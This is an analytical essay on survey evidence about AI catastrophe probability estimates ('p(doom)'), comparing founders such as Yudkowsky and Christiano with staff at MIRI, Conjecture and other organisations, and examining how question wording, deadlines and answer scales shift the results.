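# Survey evidence on catastrophe estimates among newer and established AI safety researchers

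## What the surveys compare

AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. People in the field often estimate the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, and this estimate is nicknamed p(doom). The term was in use on the web forum LessWrong by 2009, and newspapers began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. Published estimates range from well under 1% to above 99%, and some of the highest come from people who started the field.

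Since 2021, several surveys and informal polls have collected estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, together with a few facts about each respondent. They allow a rough comparison between newcomers (people with roughly two years or less in AI safety), the founders whose writing shaped the field, and everyone else who works on AI safety or its governance.

### One name for several probabilities

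"Doom" has no agreed meaning. The narrowest reading is extinction. Existential catastrophe also includes any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control of its future, whether or not people survive. One commenter under *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a 2025 LessWrong post by the user Raemon, describes people who put the chance of extinction at 20%, the chance of AI takeover at 50%, and their p(doom) at 45%. A listener who hears only the 45% may well take it for the chance that everyone dies.

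Time frames differ too. Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) to mean the chance that AI ever kills us, and that many people stretch the term to cover nuclear war and climate change. Estimates can also depend on different conditions. Raemon wants to separate the overall chance of doom from the chance if someone builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) soon and with present techniques. The overall chance also depends on whether anyone does so.

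The distinction between an independent impression and an estimate adjusted for other people's views matters especially for newcomers. An independent impression is the estimate a person would give from their own reasoning alone. In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared that year's Nobel Prize in Physics, gave estimates of above 50% on his own reasoning and 10–20% after allowing for other people's opinions. A survey respondent asked only for "your probability" could give either kind of estimate.

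### What the founders have said

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and has warned about AI for about twenty years. He was not always close to certain of catastrophe. Looking back, he puts his estimate in the early 2010s at around 50%. On 1 April 2022 he published a LessWrong post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was partly an April Fools' joke, but he was serious in arguing that humanity would not solve the alignment problem (how to make AI systems pursue what people intend), that survival was "unattainable", and that the remaining task was to improve the odds a little anyway. According to a Lawfare article about his later book, his pessimism had not changed since that post.

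The post measured dignity in log odds of survival. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, and on a log scale every doubling of the odds is an equal step. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% therefore counts for about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. Yudkowsky has since said, in an exchange that Raemon reproduces, that the post "at no point tried to give an absolute number". That seems inconsistent with how most people would read the post, which repeatedly puts the chance of survival at 0%, if only as a rounded figure.

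Yudkowsky has given at least one absolute number elsewhere. In DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky saying at their first meeting that there was a 99.5% chance AI would kill him. The profile also quotes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book Yudkowsky wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. Its central claim is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". Because that claim is conditional, a reader could accept nearly all of it and still answer a survey with a number well below 99%. For example, a reader who gives a 98% chance of death if someone builds such a system, and a 60% chance that someone builds it, would arrive at an overall estimate of about 59%.

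MIRI as an institution likewise reported growing pessimism that humanity would solve alignment in time, along with relatively more hope for international agreements to halt work on the most advanced AI, in its April 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024). Its researchers' individual estimates vary, with five who answered a 2021 survey giving between 66% and 98% on one of its questions.

By August 2025 Yudkowsky was objecting to p(doom) altogether. He made five complaints in a thread that Raemon reproduces. First, a useful estimate would depend on what people do about the risk. Second, people who give the same number may have very different models of how AI will develop. Third, the estimates are rough log odds at best, and forcing an intuition into that form may damage it. Fourth, most people lack the training in calibration (matching stated probabilities to how often things happen) that would make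 their answer meaningful. Fifth, people use the number socially as a "weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, also declines to give a figure, because he thinks asking for off-the-cuff numbers implies they matter more than they do. Others in the discussion defend the question. One commenter says the probability of AI takeover is "totally reasonable" to ask about, because anyone choosing between safety plans has to judge how each plan changes it. Another doubts that the policy question is any clearer, since it doesn't specify whose policy is meant and the answer still depends on an unstated model of the world.

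The complaint about differing models most weakens the comparison of newcomers with founders, because two groups with the same median estimate may agree on very little. Another practical consequence is that a newcomer who follows Yudkowsky closely might now leave the question blank.

### Founders who disagree with Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before founding his own research organisation, was among the early technical researchers in the field. In April 2023 he published a set of estimates for different outcomes, several of them overlapping:

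| Outcome | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| AI systems that humans build take over | 15% |
| Any AI takeover, including by AI that other AI builds | 22% |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |

*Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that collects diagrams of these numbers, shows that the larger takeover figure includes takeover by human-built AI. Christiano expects almost any takeover to happen within those ten years, so about 24 of the 46 points are for futures that humanity ruins in some other way. Lists of famous people's p(doom) usually give 50% for him. His estimate for takeover alone is less than half that, and both numbers are far from Yudkowsky's. He also warned that the figures are good to only about half a significant digit, and that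 he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

Other early figures were no closer to certainty. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave an estimate between 5% and 50% in 2011. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of takeover below 10% or above 90% in a scenario where very powerful AI arrives soon. That range excludes Yudkowsky's position. "The founders' estimate" is therefore a poor yardstick unless one says which founder. When people worry that newcomers have adopted a founder's number, they nearly always mean Yudkowsky's.

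### Why a founder's number might spread

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, described that worry in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022), published two months after the "Death with Dignity" post. Deference means adopting an estimate because someone else holds it, and Garfinkel thinks this is sensible for people who have not yet studied the arguments. Yudkowsky has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone, so beginners have reason to give his view weight. They may also adopt his estimate indirectly, by deferring to a friend who defers to him. Garfinkel was especially concerned about new members of the community, who may know little about how widely opinions in it vary.

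Most of Garfinkel's essay argues that Yudkowsky's record does not justify giving his views special weight. In 1999, for instance, Yudkowsky expected that nanotechnology capable of destroying humanity would exist by 2010. Garfinkel calls his own examples cherry-picked, and in later reflections he wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer or defend it more explicitly. Whether people actually do defer to Yudkowsky is a separate question, on which Garfinkel offers his impression and some worrying anecdotes but no count of anyone's estimates.

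In the profile that DT Next reprinted, the reporter describes routinely meeting employees of top AI companies who say, a little sheepishly, that Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction inspired their choice of career. These anecdotes are good evidence that his writing brings people into AI, but weak evidence that those people adopt his estimate of the risk of catastrophe, since many of them went to work for companies he wants shut down.

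### Three accounts and what each predicts

Newcomers to AI safety might copy the founders' estimates of catastrophe. They might instead hold much the same range of views as the wider field, because they read the same arguments or because they defer to the field as a whole. Or they might have joined because they were already alarmed, in which case the field could have had little influence on their estimates. Survey results would differ in each case.

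| If newcomers... | Shape of their answers | Compared with established researchers |
|---|---|---|
| copy Yudkowsky | A cluster near 90% or above, perhaps beside a lower group who do not copy him | Higher, with the gap closing as people form their own views |
| match the wider field | A wide spread with its middle around 20–30% | Similar median and similar spread |
| held their estimates before joining | No particular shape, but higher than among similar people who stayed out | Little gap, unless the kind of person joining has changed |

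The figure of 20–30% comes from Rob Bensinger, a MIRI employee, who surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in 2021. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports 44 people's estimates of the chance that the future will be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two causes. The median was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Individual answers ranged from about 2% to 98%. If newcomers resembled this field, their answers would be spread out in the same way, with a few near the top.

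A cluster of estimates near 90% would be strong evidence of copying, but not proof, since people who already agreed with Yudkowsky might have sought out the field. The absence of a cluster is evidence against copying Yudkowsky, but much weaker evidence against copying in general. Newcomers who copied Christiano would answer between 15% and 50%, depending on the question, and nobody could distinguish them from people whose estimates match the field's. Asking people directly whom they defer to, as one survey has done, partly avoids this problem.

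Prior belief is the hardest of the three to detect. Suppose that only people who put the chance of catastrophe above 20% join the field, and that none of them changes their mind. Newcomers and veterans would give the same answers, just as they would if newcomers had learned their estimates from the field. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to record people's estimates before they joined, or survey comparable people who never did. A commenter in the discussion that Raemon started also complains of "evaporative cooling", in which people tell anyone whose p(doom) is too high or too low that they should be ignored. If those people leave, the estimates of those who remain will be similar even though nobody has been persuaded.

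More than one of these processes can affect the same person. Someone may arrive worried, putting the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and move to 60% after a summer among people who say 90%.

### Who counts as senior

Seniority can mean years in the field, role, age or self-rated expertise, and a person can be senior by one measure and junior by another. A professor who has published on machine learning for twenty years but only recently turned to safety is senior by age and academic rank but new to the field. A 25-year-old who has worked on alignment since leaving school has more years in the field than the professor, but is junior by age and rank.

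Years in the field is the closest match to the question about newcomers, but it mixes experience with date of entry. A researcher with eight years in the field in 2026 joined before GPT-3, while one with two years joined after ChatGPT had made AI widely known. If their estimates differ, the cause may be what they learned on the job or the circumstances when they joined. Role suits surveys of leaders, such as a 2026 survey of AI safety leaders, but it misses experienced researchers who don't hold leadership positions. Age is easy to record but is a poor measure of time spent on safety. Self-rated expertise is also a problem because confident people may give more extreme estimates, whether high or low.

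Bensinger asked respondents where they worked and whether they had done "a lot" of technical safety research, or "a lot" of governance or strategy work, leaving them to decide what "a lot" meant. His data allow comparisons between technical and strategy researchers, and between MIRI and OpenAI, but not between newcomers and established researchers, because he didn't ask how many years respondents had worked in the field.

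### Mean and median

Surveys usually summarize the answers with a mean (the sum of the answers divided by the number of people) or a median (the middle answer when all are in order). For estimates of catastrophe, the two often differ. If five researchers answer 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 95%, the median is 20% and the mean is 32%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the most pessimistic researcher had answered 35% instead, the median would still be 20%, and the mean would also be 20%.

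Extreme answers mostly pull the mean above the median because the scale runs only from 0% to 100%. When the median is 20%, nobody can be more than 20 points below it, but a pessimist can be almost 80 points above. Bensinger's results fit this pattern, with means of roughly 30% and 40% on his two questions and medians of 20% and 30%.

Neither the mean nor the median reliably detects copying. If 30 of 100 newcomers have taken 95% from Yudkowsky, and the other 70 answer like a wider field whose mean is 30%, the newcomers' mean is near 50%, although few of them may believe anything close to that. Their median is the answer of someone at about the 71st percentile of the 70, and would look like the view of an ordinary, somewhat worried researcher. In a small sample, the mean can instead be too sensitive. Among ten newcomers, one person who says 95% instead of 25% raises it by seven points. Finding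 the 30 copiers, or ruling them out, requires the individual answers.

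## Estimates by employer

If founders pass their estimates on, their employees should be among the first to adopt them. MIRI's staff should give estimates close to Yudkowsky's, and staff at other organisations should give estimates close to those of their own leaders. Bensinger's 2021 survey offers one way to check, because he published individual answers along with respondents' employers where they named one. In 2023, a London company whose chief executive had a reputation for extreme pessimism surveyed its own staff.

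### Whom Bensinger asked, and what

About 117 people received the survey in May 2021 and 44 answered, a response rate of roughly 38%. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives passed the survey on at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. The figure of 117 is approximate. At OpenAI, for example, the representative posted the survey in a Slack channel of 85 people, told them to reply only if they worked on long-term AI topics, and guessed how many did.

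Both questions concerned a future whose value is "drastically less than it could have been", the first because there was too little technical safety research and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Neither mentioned extinction or set a date.

For the first question, Bensinger asked people to compare our future with that of a world that made an enormous effort on technical safety, such as ten thousand well-coordinated researchers working for 200 subjective years. Anyone who thinks even this effort might fail should give a lower answer to the first question than to the second. One respondent answered 20% and 90%, and explained that technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient.

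Many respondents called their numbers unstable. One answered 50% to the second question but added that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Since one person's answer can shift by 35 points depending on how they interpret the question, a difference of five or ten points between two employers means very little.

### MIRI and everyone else

The difference between MIRI and the other employers was far larger than that. In replies to readers, Bensinger gave these averages for the second question:

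| Employer named | People | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Any other employer, including OpenAI | 22 | 28% | 26% |
| OpenAI only | not stated | 21% | 26% |
| None | 17 | 45% | 35% |
| All respondents | 44 | 40% | 30% |

On the first question, the mean was 70% for MIRI and about 19% for people who named another employer. The MIRI sample is only five people, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap of about 50 points on both questions. Before the results came out, another forum user predicted that MIRI's answers would be much higher than everyone else's. Without the five MIRI respondents, the overall mean on the second question falls only from 40% to 35%, so they do not account for the survey's high average.

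MIRI's five answers can be reconstructed almost exactly. The lowest was 66%, the median 70% and the highest 98%. The mean was 80%, so the five add up to 400, which leaves 166 for the other two. One of those is between 66% and 70%, so the other must be at least 96%. Three of the five respondents therefore gave a probability of about two-thirds, and two were nearly certain.

Of the five respondents who said they worked at MIRI, Yudkowsky's own institute, two were nearly certain of catastrophe and three gave estimates far below the 99.5% he has since mentioned. Bensinger removed respondents' names, so Yudkowsky may be one of the two, in which case only one of the other four respondents gave a similar estimate. The other 12 people at MIRI who received the survey either didn't answer or didn't say where they worked, and nobody knows which group their estimates would have been closer to.

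Colleagues also gave similar answers at the low end. Bensinger lists five people who answered 10%, or very close to it, on both questions, and four of them worked at FHI. This may reflect a shared outlook at FHI, or people may just choose 10% as a round number for a small but serious risk. Either way, colleagues can give similar answers without having a founder who is nearly certain of catastrophe.

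The comparison between MIRI and other employers is less secure because 17 people, almost two-fifths of the sample, named no employer. Their mean estimate was 45%, well above the 28% for people who named an employer other than MIRI. Some of the 17 may have worked at MIRI. If five or six of them had answered like the declared MIRI staff, and the rest like staff elsewhere, the group's mean would be about 45%. Alternatively, worried employees of other organisations may have preferred not to attach their employer's name to a high estimate. In that case the 28% is too low, and the true gap between MIRI and everyone else is smaller than it appears.

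This group could also include people who had recently left OpenAI. Several researchers left around the end of 2020, and some of them founded Anthropic, which is not among the affiliations in the results. They would have had to write "OpenAI" or nothing. If the people who left were more worried than those who stayed, their departure lowered OpenAI's average without any individual's estimate changing.

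### Bensinger's failed prediction

The survey grew out of a forum argument in which Bensinger repeated a prediction he made in 2017. He had expected at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind to give a probability above 10% to a claim close to his first survey question. The claim was that the future would permanently lose much of its value because researchers failed to solve some technical safety problem.

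Nineteen respondents fitted that description, none of them from DeepMind, and 11 of the 19 (58%) gave more than 10%. At least two of the other eight answered exactly 10%, and counting those two would raise the share to 13 of 19 (68%), still short of the prediction. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but he accepted that the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

Another reason for caution is that respondents could know that he worked at MIRI and put a high probability on catastrophe. He warned that this, like the forum argument, might have influenced their answers. Both would presumably push answers upwards, so it is more striking that the answers were lower than he had predicted. He also checked whether MIRI's staff had been unusually keen to reply. They were about 15% of the recipients and 19% of the respondents who named an employer, a small difference.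 A survey that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett ran at about the same time had only one declared MIRI respondent and found a median of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI.

The same 19 people provide the clearest comparison between technical and strategy researchers, because Bensinger plotted the two groups on separate charts without giving averages. Ten of the 15 technical researchers gave more than 10% on the first question, compared with one of the four who did only strategy or governance work. If the two kinds of researcher did not differ, chance alone would put one or none of the four strategy researchers above 10% about 18% of the time.

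Employer may also explain some of this difference. MIRI's five respondents came from its research team, so they were probably all among the 15 technical researchers, and they probably all gave more than 10%. If so, the other ten technical researchers split evenly, with five above 10% and five not. The higher estimates among technical researchers may therefore partly reflect the views of MIRI's respondents rather than an effect of technical work.

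### Conjecture's staff in 2023

Conjecture (2023), an AI safety company in London, published estimates more pessimistic than those of most groups in Bensinger's survey. Maris Sala collected them from 23 staff members that April. The first question was about the probability of "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems" causing extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The second was about the same outcomes from AI for any reason, including deliberate misuse.

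The median was 70% on the first question and 80% on the second, and the means were 59% and 71%. Each question had 22 usable answers. Nobody gave less than 10% on either, and three people gave more than 90% on the second.

Sala based the questions on earlier public surveys so that outsiders could compare the results. The first question closely follows one that AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning researchers in 2022. Their typical answer was 10%, according to Fortune (2026). Conjecture's median was 70%, which is about 21 times as high in odds (7 to 3, against 1 to 9). Because the wording is so similar, the gap must come mainly from who answered.

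Conjecture's staff disagreed among themselves, though. On the first question, their mean answer (59%) was below their median (70%), the reverse of the usual pattern in these surveys. The half of the staff with lower estimates must therefore have averaged less than 50%, so some of them would not have stood out among Bensinger's respondents.

Conjecture listed several limitations. The questions set no deadline, and Sala suspected that most people had roughly this century in mind. Respondents were also supposed to allow for the safety work that Conjecture and others would do, so their estimates for a world without that work would presumably be higher. Two other limitations matter more for comparing newcomers with founders. The answers came from "people across teams", who may not all have been safety researchers, and the results do not include how long anyone had worked there. The results also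 omit the total number of staff, so nobody outside the company can calculate a response rate.

Connor Leahy, the company's chief executive, appears to have been more pessimistic than most of his employees. A forum commenter replying to the survey recalled that he was "at something like 90% doom". This is one person's memory, with no date or definition of doom, so it is only a rough guide. If it is about right, the median employee was 10 to 20 points below him, and about as far above the typical answers in Bensinger's survey as MIRI's staff had been.

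### Influence or sorting

The commenter who gave Leahy's estimate proposed that organisations attract people who already think roughly as their leader does. This could explain the staff's views even if Leahy and Yudkowsky did not persuade them. Leahy had founded Conjecture specifically for a world in which powerful AI arrives very soon, so few people who thought the danger remote would have applied. The staff would then be somewhat less extreme than their leader, because a leader chosen for holding an extreme view will usually hold it more strongly than the people who join.

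The commenter made a slightly different point, that Conjecture's numbers would look much the same whether or not AI is dangerous, so they are little evidence that it is. Similar numbers from Facebook's AI staff would have been much stronger evidence, because people don't join Facebook out of fear of AI. The same reasoning applies to a leader's influence. Staff who chose a leader for their shared views would agree with that leader even if the leader had never changed anyone's mind.

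Bensinger's survey suggests that sorting alone could produce estimates as high as Conjecture's, though it can't show that this happened. Of the respondents whose comments Bensinger quoted, 13 had answered 50% or more to his second question, and their mean and median were both about 66%. An employer that hired only from this group and never influenced anyone would have a staff whose average estimate was between Conjecture's mean and its median. However, the two surveys used different questions in different years, and some of the 13 probably worked at MIRI, which may already have influenced their estimates.

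Influence could produce the same result. If employees arrive with an estimate of 30% and move two-thirds of the way towards their chief executive's 90%, they end up at 70%. In a single survey taken after they joined, they would look the same as employees who already had an estimate of 70% when they arrived.

Colleagues may also converge because they see the same evidence. People who spend years on a research programme that isn't working, including its founder, could all become more pessimistic about alignment without deferring to one another. MIRI is a plausible case, since its leaders and staff worked for a long time on the same difficult problems. An outsider who saw similar estimates from a founder and staff could easily assume that the staff had deferred to the founder, even if the same disappointing results had made them all more pessimistic.

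Repeated surveys would help to separate these explanations. If sorting is the cause, new employees should be close to the founder's estimate on their first day. If influence is the cause, they should start further away and move closer. If shared evidence is the cause, the founder and the staff should move at the same time. Yudkowsky's estimate rose far enough between the early 2010s and 2022 to provide a test. Surveys of MIRI's staff over the same period would have shown whether their estimates moved with his, before his or not at all, but Bensinger's survey covers only one month of it.

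Surveying people who leave would also be informative, because evaporative cooling can happen within a single organisation too. Neither survey followed anyone after they left, although Bensinger's list of recent departures from OpenAI could have been a starting point.

Sorting is the safer assumption for Conjecture, because the company was young and openly recruited for a particular view of the future. Influence is somewhat more plausible at MIRI, where people had more time to absorb Yudkowsky's arguments. Even so, three of five MIRI respondents gave estimates near two-thirds, and the lower half of Conjecture's staff averaged below 50%. Staff at both organisations therefore probably didn't just copy a founder's number, though partial influence is quite possible at both.

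### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No AI company or safety organisation appears to have published staff-wide catastrophe estimates in 2025 or 2026. A February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders asked for a probability, but the organisers published no breakdown by employer. Claims about what Anthropic or OpenAI staff as a whole believe therefore rest on individuals' views or on surveys on other topics.

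The largest recent staff survey, *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), compared Anthropic's staff with US adults. A Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), gives the sample as 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, polled in August 2026. The study's headline results concern capabilities, productivity and jobs. For example, 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

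Sacher and colleagues found that, among both staff and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and that this link was very similar in the two groups. The groups apparently reasoned alike about jobs but started from different expectations of what AI would be able to do. Staff at different employers could likewise reason alike about catastrophe but give different estimates because some expect faster progress. Sorting could explain those expectations, since people who expect rapid progress may be more likely to join Anthropic.

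Individual estimates from Anthropic are easier to find but hard to combine. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. It also cites an earlier estimate by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Amodei's figure is higher but covers a much vaguer outcome, so the two men may not disagree. Neither figure shows what the typical employee thinks.

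Hubinger was responding to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and who resigned in September 2026. In a post quoted by TechSpot, Coxon wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas at Anthropic "the stakes are well-understood". This fits the idea that researchers who were more worried had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic. However, it is one person's impression, given during a public protest, and people who take the stakes more seriously do not necessarily give higher probabilities of catastrophe.

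Coxon also claimed that executives and senior researchers express stronger fears in private than in public, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). If he is right, averaging the public estimates of a company's best-known staff would give too low a figure, especially at companies where speaking openly is riskier. Anonymous surveys such as Bensinger's and Conjecture's reduce this problem, though some people on a staff of a few dozen may doubt that their answers are really anonymous.

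Petitions are a cruder measure of concern by employer. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the signatory list saved on 28 July. It has 1,134 named or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic is far smaller than Google or Meta, so its staff were much more likely to sign than theirs. But at least 1,334 people worked at Anthropic in August, so at most about 40% of its staff signed.

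Signing doesn't require a high catastrophe estimate. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could reasonably want the option to slow down, and someone who puts it at 60% could refuse to sign because they think the proposal is too weak. People may also sign more readily when their managers approve or their colleagues have already signed, so the workplace could influence a petition even more than an anonymous survey.

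## How question wording and answer scales change the estimate

Everyone in Bensinger's survey answered the same two questions, so the gap between MIRI and other employers can't come from the questionnaire. When newcomers in one survey are compared with established researchers in another, differences between the questionnaires could produce a gap. For example, two surveys that came out within about two weeks of each other in 2021 were sent to overlapping groups of researchers and covered similar outcomes, yet one median was 30% and the other was 10%.

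The 30% is the median for Bensinger's second question. The 10% comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), for which Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020 and received 75 answers. They mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely, and one of the three gave the overall probabilities in a reply to readers of Bensinger's results.

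They used "existential catastrophe" in its usual sense, which is broader than extinction. A catastrophe was "due to AI" if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Respondents gave a probability for three versions of the question:

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
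| At any time, if longtermists, effective altruists and rationalists put no more work or money into AI safety and governance | 32% | 25% |

The same people answered all three versions, so the differences must come from the questions. A 50-year limit halved the median. On average, respondents assigned 11 of their 23 percentage points to catastrophes after 2070. The last version asked about a world without further help from the movements that much of the field grew out of, and it multiplied the median by two and a half. Someone who takes "How likely is an AI catastrophe?" to mean "How likely is it if nobody does anything about it?" is answering something close to that last version.

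### Deadlines and the size of a disagreement

A time limit can also change how far apart two groups seem to be. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is an interview with the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people with opposed views of AI risk. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. The institute also asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including AI causing the loss of at least half the human population and a large drop in wellbeing. On that question the worried group answered 40% and the sceptics 30%.

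The institute changed the deadline and the outcome together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Karger thinks the two groups disagree strongly about when AI will become dangerous, and much less about whether it eventually will. If one group had consisted of newcomers, seniority would have appeared to have a very large effect in a survey that stopped at 2100 and almost none in one with the longer horizon.

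### A broader question with a lower answer

Deadlines can't explain the gap between the two 2021 publications, because neither headline question had one. Scope makes the gap harder to explain. Bensinger asked only about AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also counted deliberate misuse and wars that AI had made worse, so their respondents should, if anything, have given higher probabilities, not lower ones.

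Their definition was even broader if read literally. In the LessWrong discussion of *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a commenter pointed out that the definition covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear, and that they couldn't tell whether respondents had read the question that way.

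Respondents to their survey also assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and "other". The median respondent gave 50% in total to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Multiplying that by the 10% median for existential catastrophe gives roughly 5%, compared with Bensinger's 30%. Multiplying medians gives only an approximation, and some of the "other" scenarios may also have involved AI with the wrong goals. Still, the gap for similar causes is probably wider than the threefold gap between the headline medians.

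Chance is unlikely to explain all of the 17-point difference between the means. If individual answers in both surveys had a standard deviation of about 30 points, the means of two random samples of 44 and 75 people would typically differ by about 6 points by chance. However, neither group was a random sample, and the surveys differed in several other ways.

### How much less is "drastically less"?

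The organiser who replied to Bensinger thought his phrase "drastically less than it could have been" was meant to describe an existential catastrophe, but sounds more likely. People also often skip definitions, so some respondents to the earlier survey may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, despite the definition given. Both effects would make the estimates in Bensinger's survey higher than in the earlier survey.

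At least one of his respondents found the phrase ambiguous, because it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been far better or the destruction of the world. This person answered 20% to both questions, "trying to split the difference", but would have given a lower number for destruction alone and a higher one for the missed opportunity.

Bensinger would count the loss of 10% of all reachable galaxies as an existential catastrophe, but his questionnaire did not state this threshold. Readers told him that his definition was unusual, since the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term for the loss of most of humanity's potential. Bensinger argued that the threshold hardly matters to someone who thinks a failure with advanced AI would almost always destroy at least 98% of the future's value.

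The wording affects some respondents far more than others. Suppose one researcher expects AI either to go well or to kill everyone, with a 30% chance of the latter. Another puts extinction at 10% and a survivable but badly diminished future at 20%. Both can answer 30% to Bensinger's question, which covers either kind of bad outcome. Asked only about extinction, the first would still say 30%, but the second would say 10%. A newcomer who had absorbed Yudkowsky's picture of AI risk, in which there is little middle ground, would also give similar answers to the two questions, whether those answers were high or low.

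In *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*, Clarke (2021) considered vague terms one of the survey's main weaknesses. Respondents who interpret a term differently are in effect answering different questions, and the organisers may average their answers without noticing. Clarke and colleagues had tested the questionnaire in about ten calls with people who thought aloud as they filled it in. The calls improved the questions but didn't remove the problem, and for many of the concepts Clarke doubted there was a more precise definition that nearly everyone would accept.

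### Who received each survey

Both surveys invited people from MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger also invited DeepMind staff and current and recently departed OpenAI staff. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited people from eight other organisations, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington and the Partnership on AI, as well as independent researchers. Bensinger noted that more of the groups on their list focused mainly on something other than very advanced AI. Staff at those groups may well have given lower estimates, but no breakdown by organisation is available to confirm this.

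Only Bensinger's survey included OpenAI staff. Respondents who said they worked there averaged 21% on his second question, about half the overall mean, so without them his results would have been even further from the earlier survey's.

The larger share of MIRI employees in Bensinger's survey explains only about 5 of the 17 points between the two surveys' means. MIRI employed 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the other, and removing those five lowers Bensinger's mean from 40% to 35%. They would explain slightly less of the gap if the one MIRI respondent in the other survey also gave a high answer.

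More MIRI staff could be among the 17 people who named no employer. Dropping all 17, along with the five who declared MIRI as their employer, leaves 22 people with a mean of 28% and a median of 26%. The gap in means then shrinks from 17 points to 5, but the gap in medians only shrinks from 20 points to 16. This overcorrects, since some of the 17 surely worked elsewhere, and 32 people in the earlier survey named no employer either. MIRI staff could therefore explain a good part of the difference in means, but very little of the difference in medians.

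### Knowing who is asking

Respondents may have unintentionally shifted their answers towards Bensinger's known view, or may have wanted to seem suitably concerned. Bensinger had warned of this, and the organiser of the earlier survey agreed it was probably part of the explanation.

A forum user who kept a database of published risk estimates also concluded that something about Bensinger's survey in particular had either attracted people with high estimates or encouraged high answers. By this user's rough count, its results were about the fourth highest of some fifteen sets of estimates. Three earlier anonymous surveys on somewhat similar questions had all produced lower figures, which counts against the idea that researchers simply admit to more worry when they are anonymous. The user didn't expect Bensinger's reputation to have so large an effect.

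Pressure may also have pushed the other survey's answers down. One 2020 participant recalled feeling uneasy about giving 65% to things that "a bunch of reputable EAs" (effective altruists) would probably put at 10%, but gave 65% anyway. Others in the same position may have lowered their answers, and newcomers seem more likely to do so because they have less of a reputation to fall back on.

### The list of answers

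Bensinger's survey had people write their probability in a blank, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's had them choose from a list of 33 probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger objected that so many fine gradations at the bottom make low answers seem normal. The list also began with the smallest numbers, so he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to reach 65% or 80%, though he doubted that the order mattered much.

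Survey researchers have known for decades that answer options affect answers. In *Asking difficult questions*, Bless, Bohner and colleagues (1992) asked 133 people about everyday activities such as watching television and drinking coffee, randomly assigning half to a list of mostly low values and half to a list of mostly high ones. For television as a share of leisure time, the low list divided everything up to 25% into five steps and ended with "more than 25 per cent", while the high list started with "up to 25 per cent" and went on to "more than 65 per cent". Because both lists have a cutoff at 25%, researchers can compare them by counting how many people chose an answer above it.

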